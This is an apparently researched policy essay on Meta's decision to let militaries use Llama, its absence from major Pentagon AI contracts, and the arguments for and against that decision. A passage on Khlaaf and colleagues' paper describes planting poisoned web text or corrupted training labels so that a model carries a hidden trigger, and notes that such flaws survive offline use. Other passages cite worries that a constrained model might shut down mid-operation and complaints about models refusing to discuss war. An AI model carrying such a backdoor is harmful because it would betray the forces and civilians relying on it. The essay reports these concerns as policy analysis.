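Meta was not part of the Pentagon's most prominent AI agreements of 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for national security work, with contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

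Llama is also not among the models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for giving staff access to commercial chatbots. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. More than 1.3 million people used the portal in its first five months, so a typical soldier or civilian employee who tries generative AI at work now probably starts with one of Llama's competitors.

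The Pentagon also left Meta out when it made agreements in May 2026 to put commercial AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the department had wanted several suppliers, including open-source ones, and called open source "a new effort here". That description is strange, because DefenseScoop had reported Defense Llama's use on classified networks eighteen months earlier. Michael may have meant that the department was now dealing directly with companies that develop open models, whereas it had mostly got Llama through contractors.

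These lists are better evidence of Meta's weak position as a supplier than of how much the military uses Llama. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are all on the classified-network list and have all worked with Llama for government customers. They could offer it on those networks without any agreement between Meta and the Pentagon.

There is no public sign that anyone has ordered a Llama-based model under Scale AI's largest Pentagon agreement. The agreement was signed in September 2025 and was originally worth up to $100 million. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) covers the deal that raised this limit, and its headline mentions Meta because Meta is an investor in Scale. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reports that when the original agreement was signed, Scale said that, unlike other companies, it was offering end-to-end services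 and no specific language model of its own. Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI announces expanded CDAO agreement* reports that the agreement covers model development and generative AI platforms, so a military customer might be able to order a Llama-based model under it. The first project, worth $40.7 million, was for preparing data for use in AI systems.

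## Meta's reasons and the arguments for and against

Clegg's main argument for letting the military use Llama was about adoption, so Llama's absence from the Pentagon's largest AI agreements is awkward for Meta. He also argued that open-weight models suit sensitive government work, that governments are responsible for using them lawfully, and that an American company should support its country and its allies.

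### An American open standard

Clegg predicted that the world would probably settle on one open standard for AI models, as it had with Linux, the free operating system behind much of the internet, and Android, Google's phone operating system. Manufacturers, banks and online shops would then build on that standard. He thought this would happen with or without the United States, and he wanted American models to prevail over Chinese ones. Meta repeated the argument when it extended the exception in 2025, saying in a passage reprinted by Social Media Today that wide adoption of models like Llama would ensure "our shared values underpin the systems and standards adopted elsewhere".

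The comparison with Linux and Android is weak. Those systems became standards partly because other people wrote programs for them, and moving a program to a different system takes a lot of work. Language models take in text and return text, so a customer can replace one with another fairly easily. EdgeRunner, for example, has built military models on both Llama and OpenAI's weights.

Linux's terms also let any army use it without asking permission, whereas Meta decides which armies may use Llama. Meyer counted 13 uses of "open source" in Clegg's post and suggested that the post's main purpose was to present Meta's version of open source as the correct one.

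Clegg's concern about Chinese competition has held up better. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, written soon after the ChatBIT report, noted that some Chinese models already ranked among the world's top ten on a popular leaderboard, and that use of China's open models was growing, especially in poorer countries. Most countries cannot afford to train an advanced model, so they are likely to build on whichever open one serves them best. Chinese arms makers can now use domestic models too. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state-owned manufacturer NORINCO revealed an autonomous combat vehicle powered by the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025. Even Meta, in October 2026, claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable *US* open-weight model, which leaves open the possibility that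 Chinese ones are stronger.

America's allies may not want an American standard. France became eligible to use Llama in September 2025, but Grantland and colleagues report that its armed forces have framework agreements with the French developer Mistral, which fit a policy of depending less on other countries.

The standards argument is mostly a reason to release good models to everyone. It supports a military exception only indirectly, because a developer that the armed forces trust may win other customers more easily. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes defense contracts as a useful signal to such customers.

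### Control over the model

Meta says that organizations using Llama keep "complete control over both the model and their data" because they run it on their own infrastructure. They can also fine-tune it on secret material and install it on devices without an internet connection. These are advantages for an intelligence agency, which would otherwise have to trust another company with its questions. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds that customers who have the weights avoid depending on a single provider. More than 200 companies and organizations, including Meta, Palantir and Scale AI, signed the letter in July 2026.

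Meta cannot see or stop misuse of a model once others have downloaded it, and defenders of open models admit this. Just Security grants that the developer of a downloaded model cannot monitor it for harmful uses as the developer of a closed model can, at least in theory. The Microsoft letter acknowledges that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. That is a reasonable answer about cybersecurity, but it does not address misuse by a government that Meta has exempted. If an agency used Llama to spy unlawfully on its own citizens, only courts, legislators or the government's own inspectors could stop it.

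A dispute over Anthropic's Claude in 2026 showed why the Pentagon might prefer a supplier with less control over its model. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority took seriously the risk that an overly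 constrained model could shut down during an operation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full appeals court to rehear the case. Meta has no comparable control over an agency's copy of Llama, even if it objects to the agency's conduct.

In June 2026 the president signed a memorandum that turned the Pentagon's worry into policy. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it directs agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the armed forces depend on. A model that runs on the government's own computers already meets much of that requirement. Llama has not obviously benefited, though. The open-model developer that DW singled out on the Pentagon's May 2026 list of classified-network suppliers was Reflection,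 a start-up.

Armed forces that control a model must also design their own limits for it. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) argues that they should adapt the safeguards in commercial models for their own protection, not simply remove them. Discouraging users from killing people makes little sense in a weapon-planning tool, but an army still needs its software to stay within its orders and the law.

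### Relying on governments to act responsibly

Besides international law, Clegg cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy as a standard for governments. The United States introduced the Declaration in February 2023, and 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November that year, according to Steene and Jenks (2023) in a piece of the same name. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, had helped develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks was a senior legal adviser in the US Army.

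The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), archived by AGORA, lists ten measures. States should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of military AI lawful, and senior officials should oversee systems with high-consequence applications. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses and undergo rigorous testing throughout its life. Armed forces should be able to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by switching it off. They should also train staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI" in the declaration covers everything from weapons to payroll software, so the measures also apply to mundane uses of Llama.

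The Declaration is not legally binding, so it adds nothing to a state's obligations under international law, though the law of armed conflict already binds every state. It creates no body to check compliance. It calls for military AI to be transparent and open to audit, but Steene and Jenks say this means transparency only to a state's own defense personnel.

Llama fits poorly with two of the measures. Defense personnel are supposed to be able to audit a system's data sources, but Meta has not published the data it trained Llama on. Unless Meta shares that information privately, a military can audit only what its contractors added. Systems are also supposed to have well-defined uses, which is difficult for a general-purpose model. A contractor can meet this requirement more easily with a narrow tool, such as Oracle's for aircraft maintenance, than with an assistant that answers any question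 a planner types.

US policy has changed since Clegg's post, which Meta published the day before the 2024 presidential election. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a new non-binding declaration on military AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that the United States declined, although it had endorsed a similar non-binding document at an earlier summit. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the United States as stepping back from leadership on military AI.

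The US did not cancel its endorsement of the earlier Declaration when it declined to sign the new document. The White House also says that commanders remain accountable for their use of AI and that agencies will never use it for unlawful surveillance of Americans. But Meta relied on political commitments that a later government can neglect, and it cannot take back the weights if that happens.

### Patriotism, business and lobbying

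Clegg wrote that Meta owed its success partly to American entrepreneurial spirit and democratic values, and that it wanted to support the security of the United States and its closest allies. Meta also had business reasons. Deccan Herald reported that the company had lagged behind some rivals in AI and released its models openly to catch up. By August 2024, users had downloaded the models more than 350 million times. Two people familiar with the company said its executives feared harsh regulation of open-source AI by the US government and others.

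Congress was then considering the ENFORCE Act, a bill to authorize export controls on AI models. Just Security warned that it could effectively stop American developers from releasing open-weight models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, described the bill more narrowly, as covering models that make weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to develop. The foundation said Meta was lobbying against it. Meyer called Clegg's post a "lobbying extravaganza", and Congress would have more reason not to restrict Llama if it saw the model as a tool of the US military.

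These motives do not make the decision wrong, since a company can profit from a policy that also helps its country. But the Muse Glimmer license does not exclude any army, even China's, which suggests that adoption matters more to Meta than choosing which militaries benefit. Meta could answer that its ban had never kept Llama away from Chinese researchers, so dropping it did little harm.

### Whether ChatBIT prompted the announcement

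Meta almost certainly made its decision before Reuters reported on ChatBIT, although Clegg's post appeared three days after the report and could be read as a reply to it. On Meta's earnings call of 30 October, two days before the report, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned that Meta was helping public bodies adopt Llama across the federal government, as Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* recalled. He did not mention the military, so the remark alone does not prove that Meta had already decided to make an exception. The contractors' work is stronger evidence, because Lockheed Martin and Scale AI were both building on Llama before the report appeared. Meyer also doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a couple of days.

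The AI Now Institute's *AI admin tools pose a threat to national security* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also opened their models to US national security users in 2024, and Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir and Amazon within days of Clegg's post.

The report may still have affected when Meta published the post and what Clegg emphasized. Reuters had contacted Meta for comment, so the company knew the story was coming. Deccan Herald reported that the story increased executives' fears of regulation, and Republican congressman Michael McCaul cited it as a reason to pass the ENFORCE Act. Even if Meta had planned the post earlier, writing about the US military's use of Llama was a convenient response to headlines about Chinese military use.

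### Objections to the decision

Zena Assaad, a senior lecturer in engineering at the Australian National University, objected in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. The objection is legally weak because Meta may waive its own terms, but it is a fair criticism of Meta's consistency. Meta had listed military use among activities that risk death or bodily harm, and Clegg did not explain why the risk was now acceptable.

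Assaad also argued that people who use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger may contribute to military programs without knowing it, since Llama powers AI features in those apps and companies often train models on what users type. For this to happen, Meta would have to train a new version of Llama on users' conversations and release it, because new conversations do not change the weights an agency has already downloaded. Assaad acknowledged that Meta had not been open about its training data, which makes the worry hard to confirm or dismiss.

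Her concern applies more clearly to software developers. Clegg credited "the contributions of thousands of developers around the world" for open source's faster innovation and better products. Developers who published improvements to Llama while its terms prohibited military use might reasonably have expected armies not to benefit from their work, but Meta later permitted that use without asking them.

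Assaad's third objection is that openness makes military systems fragile. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some programmers altered open-source software to display anti-war messages or delete files on Russian and Belarusian computers. This example applies better to fine-tuned copies of Llama from strangers than to Meta's official weights, which outsiders cannot edit. Her stronger point is that an adversary can study an open model for weaknesses.

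*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) makes a broader case against commercial models in military systems. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, and Meredith Whittaker leads the messaging service Signal. They published the paper in October 2024, before Meta's announcement, and most of their objections apply to closed models as much as to Llama.

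Khlaaf and colleagues warn that commercial models could be sabotaged. Developers train large models on text from across the web, where an attacker can plant material that makes the finished model misbehave. Workers who write or rate training examples could do similar damage. Militaries normally demand a record of every component of a system and its origin, but commercial developers cannot provide one for all their data and labor. Khlaaf and colleagues also cite Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

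Meta's argument about control addresses only part of this concern. Running Llama offline keeps an agency's secrets off other companies' servers, but it does not remove a flaw that someone planted before the agency downloaded the model. Engineers can examine open weights more closely than a closed model, though they may still miss a hidden trigger.

Khlaaf and colleagues also worry that personal information in training data could help a military, including a hostile one, identify and track civilians. They consider limits on releasing weights futile, because attackers can extract training data through ordinary queries and imitate a model by training another on its answers. That claim goes too far, because an imitation takes work and may be worse than the original, which anyone can get by downloading Llama. Still, if an agency replaced Llama with a closed model, their main concerns would remain.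 They want governments to assess whether militaries can build models without commercial sources, though they concede that those models would also make mistakes.

In a later piece for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argued that generative models cannot handle the unfamiliar situations that arise in war. She added that having a human approve a model's suggestions is a weak safeguard, because automation bias is likely to affect that person's judgment. The poor bomb advice that weapons experts identified for The Intercept is the kind of error she has in mind, though it came from an advertisement. The institute extends the warning to routine work such as coding and data processing. It therefore applies to most of the examples in Clegg's post, which were routine. Even a model used only for maintenance could endanger an aircrew if it misread a repair manual.

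### Support for the decision and for open models

The Foundation for American Innovation supported the decision but added "Better late than never", claiming that China's military had already been using a Llama-based model for at least five months. That comparison is overstated, because no one has shown that Chinese forces put the model, ChatBIT, into service. The foundation's underlying complaint, that the ban mainly held back Americans, does not depend on this claim.

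Contractors, who had a commercial interest in the decision, also supported it. Scale AI's Dan Tadross complained about models that refuse to discuss war. His complaint is an argument for letting defense firms change a model's behavior, whether or not Meta also gives the weights to the public.

Much of the other support is for open models in general, and a person could accept it and still want Meta to keep its military ban. Just Security argues that open models let researchers and companies build on one another's work, and cites research suggesting that they would give the Pentagon more suppliers and better cybersecurity. It does not discuss Meta's exception. The 2026 presidential memorandum tells agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology, but does not favor Llama.

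The Foundation for American Innovation praised the exception but called Meta's plan to keep releasing ever more powerful models "a grave mistake". It was concerned that later models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that China's military could download them on the day of release. It was not worried about the Llama models of 2024, since Chinese developers could already build similar ones. It also rejected Zuckerberg's comparison with the safety of Linux, arguing that programmers who find a flaw in Linux can read the code and propose a repair, but nobody can correct a language model's vast array of numbers in the same way.

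Just Security, by contrast, warns that restricting future releases of American open models would give China much of the world market. Meta has since continued its open releases with Muse Spark Open, which has twice as many parameters as the largest Llama model available when Clegg wrote.
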